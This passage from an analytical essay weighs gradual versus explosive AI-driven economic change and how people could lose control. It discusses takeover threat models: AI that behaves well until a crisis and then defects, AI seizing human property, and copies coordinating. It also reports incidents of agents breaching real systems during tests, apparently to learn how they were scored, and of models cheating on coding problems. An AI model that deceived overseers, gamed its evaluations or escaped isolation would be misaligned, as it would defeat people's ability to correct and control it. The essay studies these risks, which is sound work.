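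Barnett and his co-founders think the owners would lose. They note that social spending has risen for a century as countries have become richer, and that progressive taxes have survived although the wealthy would prefer to abolish them. They also point to child labour, which declined as machines made families rich enough to do without it. These are precedents for supporting people who don't work, but they all come from societies that still needed most adults to work, and the children had parents to support them.

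### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' need for people has protected people more than we usually notice. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them. A company has to offer jobs that workers will accept and products that customers can afford. A government has to keep enough people productive, loyal and willing to obey the law.

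Consumers get most of their money by working. Their spending is about 70% of American output, so what they want largely determines what companies produce. If AI does the work, less money reaches households by default, and companies have less reason to serve them. AI may also take over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment. A firm that has people check every decision could lose customers to faster competitors. Young people might stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon, which would speed up the change.

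Governments depend on people in several ways:

- **Taxes:** A state that lives off its citizens' incomes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. A state that lives off AI profits has less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to ignore citizens more.
- **Force:** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families may lose their loyalty. Automated forces would remove this check, while AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew.
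- **Administration:** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for people to follow or challenge.

Culture is the third part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, so a belief could keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who held it. The evidence for this is thin. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted its replies online in 2023, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate it easily. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this has done little harm.

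Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence the state, as tobacco companies did for decades. People could lose power this way even if nobody planned it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

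The steps are plausible, but usefulness is not the only source of political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet receive some of the largest government payments in rich countries, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that established rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. They are not conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

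*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Society might not stay calm enough for that if wages collapsed and voters lost influence. Strikes, new laws or unrest could slow that progress, especially if they came before governments had automated their police.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

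Christiano had already described a gradual loss of control in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He starts from the fact that AI is easier to train on goals that people can measure. A police force can count reported crimes, but it can't directly count the crimes it prevents. A powerful AI told to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. Similarly, companies would become better at making profits by manipulating customers, and investors would have growing wealth on paper but less control over how it was used. People would fix the worst problems until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

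In the other half of the story, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Later, during a war or another crisis, many of them could stop cooperating at once. Christiano also imagines a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

Christiano's account, unlike Kulveit's, depends on a technical failure. It describes what happens if nobody learns how to make AI pursue what people really want. In the discussion below his post, Christiano said he thought people would probably solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the post made the outcome sound too mild, since AI would end up controlling all military force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within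 about a year of things going wrong. "Gradual" in his story can therefore mean a period that most people would barely notice, rather than the decades Erdil has in mind.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano said the change becomes irreversible when people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers (more than 12 for every person alive). People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

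### What Erdil and Besiroglu expect

Erdil accepts much of this picture. He told Patel that he expects AI systems to drive most of the economy eventually and become much more powerful than people. He thinks the systems could probably take over if they somehow coordinated and decided to.

Erdil doubts that AI systems would seize human property. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, he says, but has little to gain from it. AI systems would also start as a small part of the existing economy and develop within its laws and customs, which help them coordinate with one another as well as with people. Seizing human property would damage those rules, and AI systems would gain very little from it if they already received almost all income. Erdil also questions whether AI systems would act as a group, any more than young people do.

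Besiroglu adds that conflicting goals don't usually cause wars unless something also prevents a deal, such as a mistake about who is stronger or a piece of land that one side considers sacred. AI and people could avoid the damage of fighting by negotiating. He thinks AI might gradually come to determine what happens in the world, which could benefit people by giving them access to a far larger economy and better technology.

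Neither of them thinks permanent human control is a sensible goal. Even without AI, Erdil would be surprised if biological humans with a recognisable culture still made all the important decisions in a million years. Patel replied that AI would change the direction of history as well as its speed, and that slower change lets more of the people now alive influence the result. Some of this disagreement is about values, which forecasts can't settle. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *You Better Mechanize*, his critical review of the interview, that the founders don't mind outcomes that he minds very much.

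### Conquest, copies and bargains

Patel offered the East India Company as a counterexample to the claim that trade keeps the peace. It traded with the Mughal Empire and relied on Indian workers and local markets, but conquered much of India. Erdil agreed that the case was relevant but said he would not go into it.

The Company, however, had far more to gain than Erdil's AI systems would. The table shows how much AI systems could increase their income by taking everything people had left, if the seizure did no damage.

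| People's share of income | Human income if the economy is 10 times as large | Human income if it is 100 times as large | Rise in AI's income from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 times today's | 50 times today's | 100% |
| 20% | 2 times today's | 20 times today's | 25% |
| 5% | Half of today's | 5 times today's | 5% |
| 1% | A tenth of today's | Same as today's | 1% |

Erdil's argument is strong in the bottom rows, where AI would risk a stable legal system to raise its income by a few per cent, but weak in the top row, where AI could double its income. The dangerous period is therefore the middle of the transition, if AI gains the power to win a conflict while people still own much of the economy. The argument is also not very reassuring, because people become safe from robbery only once they own a relatively small share of the economy. They could still be rich, but only if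 the economy had grown enormously.

Divisions among AI systems might not protect people either. Patel pointed out that Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him while he was conquering Mexico, and the Aztecs lost anyway. Copies of the same AI may also work together more easily than Spanish commanders did, since they share their training and can exchange information with little effort. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that AI-run companies could merge without the coordination problems of human firms. To gain an advantage, some countries might allow these mergers, which could continue until one AI ran the whole economy.

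Bargaining prevents waste, but it doesn't guarantee fair terms. Suppose people and AI systems are dividing an income of 100, and a war would cost each side 10. If each side is equally likely to win everything, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both do better with any deal that gives people between 40 and 60. If the AI side has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 85 from fighting, while people can expect a net loss. People would then do better to accept almost nothing than to fight, and the AI side would do better to fight than to give them more than 15.

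Patel's example was the Opium Wars, after which China made concessions to Britain. The concessions may have been better for China than fighting on, but not better than never having met the British. Besiroglu replied that a peaceful shift is much less worrying. It would kill fewer people, but it could still leave people with very little.

Research on the causes of war also describes how a deal may fail because one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to keep it, a problem Besiroglu didn't mention to Patel. People could negotiate a 50% share while they still did essential work, then have no way to enforce it 20 years later. The existing legal system might hold AI to such a promise, as Erdil hopes, but only while people or well-behaved AI systems had enough power to enforce the law.

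### The behaviour of AI agents

Erdil thought the behaviour of existing AI systems was probably the strongest argument against a takeover. He asked Patel to imagine the models of 2025 attempting one. Patel objected that some models had been caught planning to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared them to students who find the answers printed on the back of the test.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and almost nobody catches it plotting against humanity. They say harmful behaviour, such as blackmail in tests, is rare and resembles human wrongdoing. They expect companies to make AI safer as engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults. AI would spend a long time being powerful but not all-powerful, as Microsoft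 is today, and people could correct mistakes during that stage.

The events of 2026 weaken this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In OpenAI's case, METR found that the attack involved hundreds of agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another. Polite behaviour in a chat window evidently doesn't reliably predict what agents do when they pursue a goal with little supervision, and agents can coordinate without anyone asking them to. But METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to take over the world.

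The incidents fit more easily with the case for gradual correction, since the companies discovered the problem and tightened their controls. But Christiano had also foreseen a weakness in that approach. If people become good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a failure too large to reverse. Faults also get harder to fix as the economy comes to depend on the faulty systems. An AI company can pause a training run for two weeks, but a country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all run on AI could not easily switch it off for that long.

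### Whether people can choose to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would say that people and institutions decide how much control to hand over. A bank doesn't have to let AI approve loans on its own just because the AI is able to, and it has a good reason not to if the AI makes expensive mistakes.

Competition may leave institutions little choice but to replace people with AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Barnett and his co-founders therefore conclude that companies and countries that use AI only to assist people will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same pressure but regard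 it as the main danger, while Barnett and his co-founders want to speed it up.

The faster AI makes the economy grow, the further a cautious country falls behind its rivals. Suppose human checks reduce a country's growth by a sixth. If its rivals grow by 3% a year and it grows by 2.5%, it will be about 5% behind after ten years, which voters might accept. If its rivals grow by 30% and it grows by 25%, it will be about a third behind and may worry about its defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is therefore much stronger if growth stays near its usual rate than if the gradualists are right about explosive growth.

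But Barnett and his co-founders' evidence is mostly about invention. They point out that two people filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and that Spain and the Aztecs independently developed cities, taxes and irrigation. These examples suggest that someone will build AI able to do every job, but they are much weaker evidence about who will own that AI or which decisions it will make. They cite nuclear weapons as a technology too useful to give up, but the countries that built them still leave the decision to fire them to people. Governments could also keep people in command of automated armies and police, although it would be difficult to check that their rivals did the same.

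Competition also leaves countries some choice over who owns AI companies. A country could give every citizen shares in these companies without slowing them down much. Citizens would have the most bargaining power to demand this while they still did the bottleneck tasks, but their wages would be rising then, so many might see no need.

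## Does general-purpose status imply a normal future?

Many people who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth expect it to follow the path of earlier inventions. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their view as an expectation that AI's effects will "fit inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology". Written out in full, the argument is:

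1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. General-purpose technologies spread slowly.
3. Past general-purpose technologies left growth moderate and people in charge.
4. So AI will leave growth moderate and people in charge.

General-purpose status does not imply a normal future. A general-purpose technology has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. A technology could meet this definition whether it raised growth to 4% a year or to 40%, and regardless of who makes the decisions. The slow spread of such technologies is a finding from historical studies of electricity and similar cases, not part of the definition.

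The argument therefore relies on induction, or reasoning from past cases to a new one. It would be a proof if every general-purpose technology, past or future, had to leave growth moderate and people in charge. But AI is one of those technologies, so nobody could know this without already knowing what AI will do.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett can accept the argument's premises and still reject its conclusion. They expect AI to spread through the whole economy over years or decades, and they don't dispute what happened with electricity. Yet Erdil and Barnett predict a "general automation explosion" in an essay for Epoch AI, and Erdil considers a "broader economic singularity" quite plausible. A consistent story in which AI spreads slowly and growth later explodes, even an unlikely one, is enough to show that the argument is invalid, because a valid argument can't have true premises and a false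 conclusion.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* is a more alarmed critique, and it also denies that slow effects make AI normal. Yet it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not use the four-step argument. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal and placing AI among the normal ones. Their claims are about what slows a technology down, and need separate answers. But the four-step argument is common in public debate, and although it does not prove that the future will be normal, it could still be good evidence that a normal future is likely.

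### What 24 past technologies can tell us

In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies. The list starts with the domestication of plants and animals and includes writing, printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. If all 24 led to a normal future, how confident should we be that AI will too?

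A simple answer comes from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If *s* out of *n* past cases had a certain result, the chance that the next case will have it is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With 24 normal cases out of 24, the chance is 25/26, or about 96%. The rule assumes that, before looking at any cases, we thought every possible share of normal technologies was equally likely. It also assumes that AI is a typical member of the group.

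In their 2023 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu gave the objection from past technologies only a 1 to 10% chance of blocking explosive growth if AI could do most or all work, which is far from 96%.

The count of 24 normal cases is questionable. Nanotechnology, the last technology on the list, can't yet count as normal, because Lipsey and his colleagues expected its main effects later this century. Leaving it out barely changes the answer, since 24/25 is still 96%. A more serious problem is that many of the technologies depended on one another. Railways and iron steamships ran on steam, and cars and aeroplanes used the internal combustion engine. If the list contains only eight independent cases, the chance falls to 90%. And if AI is a late stage of the computer, which is already on the list, we don't yet know whether the computer was normal.

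Whether the older technologies were normal depends on the test. None of them led to growth of 30% a year, so they were all normal by that test. But 30% would be extraordinary because it is ten times the present rate, so it seems fairer to ask whether earlier technologies raised growth far above the rate of their own time. By this test, farming and steam do not look normal. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the growth rate has risen about 30-fold since agriculture began. If we count the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system as exceptions, 20 of the 24 technologies were normal, and the chance that AI will be normal falls to 21/26, or 81%.

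Ten of the technologies on the list are older than the steam engine. Under the same rule, someone in 1750 who thought all ten were normal would have given the next one, steam, an 11/12 (92%) chance of being normal. Forecasts made with 92% confidence are sometimes wrong, but this one would have been wrong about the largest economic change in thousands of years.

The critic in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls this reasoning from past changes the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who wrote that a small river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. Taken to its limit, the critic says, such reasoning would rule out any change larger than all earlier ones. Laplace's rule is less extreme. After 24 normal technologies, it gives a 24/49 chance, or almost half, that at least one of the next 24 will be abnormal.

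### Whether AI is typical

None of the technologies on the list turned labour into something that investment could multiply. Draught animals came closest, since a farmer could breed more oxen and save a lot of human effort, but each plough still needed someone to guide it. Farming also added workers by feeding more people, but each increase took a generation, and the new workers ate much of the extra food.

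If AI can do a worker's whole job, it belongs to a group with no past members. With *s* and *n* both at zero, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half. This is only the rule's starting assumption, because the record provides no evidence. The table combines the two possibilities, and its left-hand column is the chance that AI turns out to be a typical general-purpose technology rather than a replacement for workers.

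| Chance that AI is typical | Chance of a normal future if all 24 technologies were normal | Chance if 20 of the 24 were normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 81% |
| 75% | 85% | 73% |
| 50% | 73% | 65% |
| 25% | 62% | 58% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of replacing workers outright, and has no other evidence, should therefore put the chance of a normal future at about 65 to 73%. That is still above one half, so the record deserves some weight, but the answer depends much more on whether AI can replace workers than on how many earlier technologies we count. The growth models described earlier are meant to improve on the estimate of one half in the bottom row by working out what would happen in a case with no historical precedent.

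Past technologies are a better guide to some of AI's effects than to others. Thompson lists several things that were normal in the past:

- **Bubbles and monopolies:** Railways and Standard Oil are his examples.
- **Jobs:** The internal combustion engine removed farm work, and people found other jobs.
- **Safety:** American meatpacking and coal mining were chaotic until regulation caught up.
- **Attack and defence:** Locks and lockpicks improved together without destroying the world.

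Investors would still be prone to bubbles even if AI could replace workers, so the history of bubbles is still useful. The history of jobs is less reassuring. Farm workers displaced by tractors could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do that work. If AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to, that reason no longer applies.

So far AI looks typical. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. This is good evidence that AI doesn't replace workers yet, but it does little to show which of the two forecasts is right, because gradualists also expect people to remain essential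 for years.

### Horsepower and intelligence

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical precedent for the gradualist-transformative view. Besiroglu also uses it to argue against a research-led explosion, comparing talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling that period a "horsepower explosion".

He and Erdil gave Patel several examples of inventions that depended on changes elsewhere. The light bulb rests on a simple idea, that a hot enough object glows, but Thomas Edison had to try many filaments to find one that lasted. Homes in 1880 had no electricity, so to sell the bulb he also had to build power stations and run lines to the houses. Erdil thinks better smelting at the end of the nineteenth century may have been crucial for aircraft, because it made metal easier to work with. Solar panels improved as companies made more of them, and nobody 20 years ago had a design for the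 panels of 2025.

These examples support the claim that brilliant AI researchers alone would not be enough. Most inventions need materials, factories and customers, and people often discover what works only by producing it on a large scale. Erdil told Patel that the world contains too much detail to work out by reasoning without going out and observing it.

The Industrial Revolution also shows that growth rates can rise many times over. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, and 4.9% from 1950 to 1973. The growth rate therefore rose roughly fifteenfold. The same increase from today's 3% would bring growth to about 46% a year, so there is a precedent for a change as large as the one gradualists predict.

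The Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for the speed of the predicted acceleration. The fifteenfold increase in the growth rate took about 140 years, from around 1820 to the middle of the post-war boom. If AI raised the growth rate at the same pace, a tenfold increase would take almost 120 years, and growth would not reach 30% until the 2140s. When Besiroglu recommended the Industrial Revolution as a guide, Erdil immediately objected that it was "very slow". Besiroglu replied that he was thinking of the new products, not the pace.

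The gradualists' much faster forecast depends on the argument that factories can make AI workers faster than people can raise children, and that argument doesn't come from history. Someone who judged only by the Industrial Revolution would expect profound changes over several generations, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The horsepower comparison is also a weak argument against an intelligence explosion because a sufficiently capable AI might make many of the complementary changes itself. People had to make them for the steam engine, which couldn't draft a new company law or design a better bank. Besiroglu answers that a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main thing holding back the world economy today. Even with better reasoning, supply chains would still have to improve and customers would still have to want the products.

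Patel suggested a way round this. AI could build a city of robot factories in the desert, which would build more robot factories and grow by 10,000% a year while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion on a fixed number of chips, because the robots would expand the physical economy as well as the software. But chip factories need materials and equipment from all over the world, and a desert city would have to reproduce that entire network. He thought the smallest economy that could sustain rapid growth might be much smaller than the world's, though probably larger than one city's.

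Erdil thinks AI will spread widely mainly because using the existing economy is cheaper than starting again. This is a reasonable prediction about profit-seeking companies, but it is less reliable for a government preparing for war, which might accept a great deal of waste to keep its robots and chips in one place. Companies might also prefer a smaller, separate AI economy if regulation made wide adoption very difficult. Erdil expects broad automation to be the most efficient path, but the horsepower comparison doesn't rule out a narrower one.

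### When AI can replace a worker outright

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why AI products wouldn't spread slowly, given that companies would have to learn what customers wanted. Erdil's answer raises the most serious objection to combining gradualism with explosive growth. He accepted that AI has contributed little to growth so far partly because companies have to rearrange their work to use it. But an AI that could directly replace a worker might not require this, because companies already know how to take on new employees. He said that even in a difficult job, a new person might become productive within about six months.

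Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from rebuilding factories and rearranging the work. If an AI worker can start in an unchanged office, the history of electricity is no longer a guide to how quickly AI will spread. An opponent could therefore accuse gradualists of using that history to explain a slow start and then abandoning it when they predict explosive growth.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Besiroglu estimated that an economy of AI workers could double in about a year. Suppose each new AI worker produces nothing for τ years because its employer first has to reorganise, and the economy reinvests its income at the same rate as before. Steady growth then has to satisfy

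$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

Here *r* is 0.69, the continuous growth rate that doubles output in a year, and *g* is the continuous growth rate with the delay. The table converts *g* into ordinary yearly growth.

| Delay before an AI worker is productive | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 6 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 25% |
| 20 years | 10% |
| 40 years | 6% |

Erdil's six-month delay would hardly affect growth. A delay of 40 years, about the time between the first practical light bulbs and the productivity boom of the 1920s, would reduce growth to 6%, which is remarkable for the world economy but only a fifth of the explosive rate of 30%. Growth stays above 30% only if the delay is shorter than about 3.7 years. So even if AI workers are as cheap as Besiroglu thinks, explosive growth requires companies to adopt them many times faster than they adopted electric motors.

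Gradualists can answer part of the accusation because they don't rely much on the history of adoption to explain the slow start. Neither of the 2025 essays by Epoch AI and Erdil uses the term "general-purpose technology". The closest reference is to Sam Altman's view that AI may resemble the transistor in some ways and spread throughout the economy. Erdil's date of 2045 comes mainly from extending revenue trends and estimating how much computing power AI will need. He thinks AI will take decades to become good enough to replace workers, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people will take decades to adapt even if AI improves quickly.

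If a company released an AI in 2028 that could do everything people do at a computer, Erdil's slow forecast would be wrong, and he would have little reason to expect another 20 years of delay. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect decades of reorganisation and legal change.

An AI that replaces workers would still be a general-purpose technology under the standard definition. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg required the technology to make research more productive in the industries that adopt it. They didn't require those industries to invent something before the technology becomes useful. An AI worker that can do research would meet their condition better than the electric motor did, because every industry could use it for research. It would also lack the main reason earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. The weak points in the four-step argument would then be the claim that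 such technologies spread slowly and the leap to its conclusion.

Besiroglu told Patel that faster growth requires complementary innovations in other industries, which seems to conflict with Erdil's remark that they might not be necessary. The two claims are compatible if Erdil meant adoption within a company and Besiroglu meant growth across the economy. One company may be able to put an AI accountant to work within six months, but the whole economy can't employ a billion of them until someone builds the chips and power stations. AI that fits into existing jobs would remove much of the delay inside companies, but not the delays in construction and supply.

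Companies would probably still reorganise later. Erdil and Patel discussed what a firm with only AI workers might look like. A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, with everything they had learned. It could also train its workers to share the owners' goals, which would ease the principal-agent problem, where employees' interests differ from their employer's. Patel imagined thousands of copies of one chief executive checking every piece of code and answering every customer.

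A firm like this would differ from today's companies at least as much as a factory with a separate motor for each machine differed from one with belts and shafts. Putting an AI in a human worker's job is like connecting an electric motor to the old shafts. But the shafts limited what a factory could gain from its first motor, while an AI worker adds labor, the input companies are shortest of. Output could therefore rise a great deal before anyone redesigned the firm, and again afterwards.

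The gradualist-transformative view therefore applies the two accounts to different periods. In the early years, AI is a tool that companies have to learn to use, much like earlier general-purpose technologies. Later, it becomes a workforce that investment can expand. A technology can change in this way, so the view is consistent, but its supporters can't use the history of electricity as evidence for the later stage.

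They also have to show that the early obstacles will disappear, and some of those have nothing to do with ability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious costs of failing to modernise it. An AI controller might be better than any person and still be unable to start work because no law allows it to take responsibility for an aircraft. Erdil's figure of six months applies only if an employer is free to hire the AI. For many jobs, that depends on licences, insurance and the courts, which a better AI doesn't automatically change.

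Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. People may thus make little use of a new ability even when it is immediately available. But users had to know when a slower model was worth choosing, whereas managers already know how to give work to someone else, so the figure is better evidence about AI as a tool than about AI as an employee.

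### The dispute over "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the objection that AI will be too important to be normal by saying that they never claimed its effects would be small. In their guide, they point out that their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and that they expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the subject do. They titled the essay "AI as Normal Technology" instead of "AI as *a* Normal Technology" because they were describing a way to think about AI, rather than assigning it to a category.

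Even moderate growth changes the world if it lasts. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes ten times as large in 78 years, while one growing at 30% takes just under nine. Erdil told Patel that some economists object to explosive growth by asking how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal can become. But they wouldn't object to ordinary growth that reached the same level of output more slowly. If a tenfold larger economy is possible at all, the difficulty of improving haircuts can't rule out the faster path.

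Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI's benefits and harms come from its use rather than its invention, so people have many opportunities to influence what happens. They describe this claim as very weak and, to many readers, "almost tautological". Gradualists could agree with much of it, since they also expect most of AI's value to come from its use throughout the economy.

The disagreement is clearer once we specify how far into the future "normal" extends. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to predict the endpoint, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers. This limit is sensible, but it means their thesis can't rule out explosive growth later in the century, and citing it for that purpose overstates their claim.

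If people in 1780 could not foresee electricity, we probably cannot foresee the details of an economy run by AI in 2070 either. This is also a fair criticism of the gradualists. We may learn from Erdil and Besiroglu's equations that such an economy could grow very quickly without learning much about what living in it would be like.

Some of the confusion comes from the label. The Jotwell reviewer predicted that "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase like "surveillance capitalism". Such a phrase is easy to repeat but hard to qualify. Thompson insists that the debate is about far more than a word, because people's opinions on AI policy follow from how normal they think AI is.

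Other critics ask whether the label fits even the future that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Some readers think Narayanan expects AI systems that the head of a large company could trust with most of the important decisions. Electricity and the internet never took on that role. When machines took over heavy physical work, people moved into jobs that required more thinking, and it is not obvious where they would go if machines did most of the thinking too. One reply is that company heads might consult many specialised tools, none of which resembles a human mind. That would make the technology less strange, but the company would still be run largely on advice from machines.

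Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is whether the person in charge can still say no. They argue that keeping AI under control isn't especially hard and doesn't require first solving the problem of giving it the right values. They treat this as separate from their economic argument and acknowledge that someone could accept only one of the two. A reader could therefore believe that AI will spread slowly and still worry that people will lose control of it.

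Control also depends on what people contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. The critic in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in AI also improves the human who uses it. The critic gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov then promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued for years that they could beat the best computer alone. According to the critic, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. A player who adds nothing to the team can still make the moves, but the computer determines how the game goes.

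Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess and attribute it to the computer's speed. They expect people to keep up in most other areas. Their guide repeats two testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that machines also overtake people for reasons other than speed. Human accuracy at predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This doesn't refute either prediction, since forecasting an election is very different from working out the shape of a molecule. But the prediction about persuasion matters for control, because a person who is easily persuaded is a weak check on a machine.

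"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that human labour would not become superfluous even if AI could one day do every task that people do today, because new tasks would appear, many of them in directing and checking AI. Gradualists expect AI to take over the new tasks as well, including the checking.

People might keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. The economist Alex Imas, whose view the critic discusses, expects a growing share of spending to go to goods and services that are valuable because a particular person provided them. The critic is mildly doubtful, noting that people now spend at least 20 times as much on film and television as on theatre. Even if Imas is right, this work would protect people's incomes better than their control. A country could pay millions of people to cook, teach and perform while AI ran its companies and advised its government.

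Suppose a bank uses AI to assess every loan. If its managers understand the recommendations, reject some of them and could go back to human loan officers, the bank is using AI as a normal technology, even if the bank grows much faster. If AI also does the managers' work and the shareholders can't tell good advice from bad, people no longer run the bank, though they still own it. AI would be a general-purpose technology in both cases.
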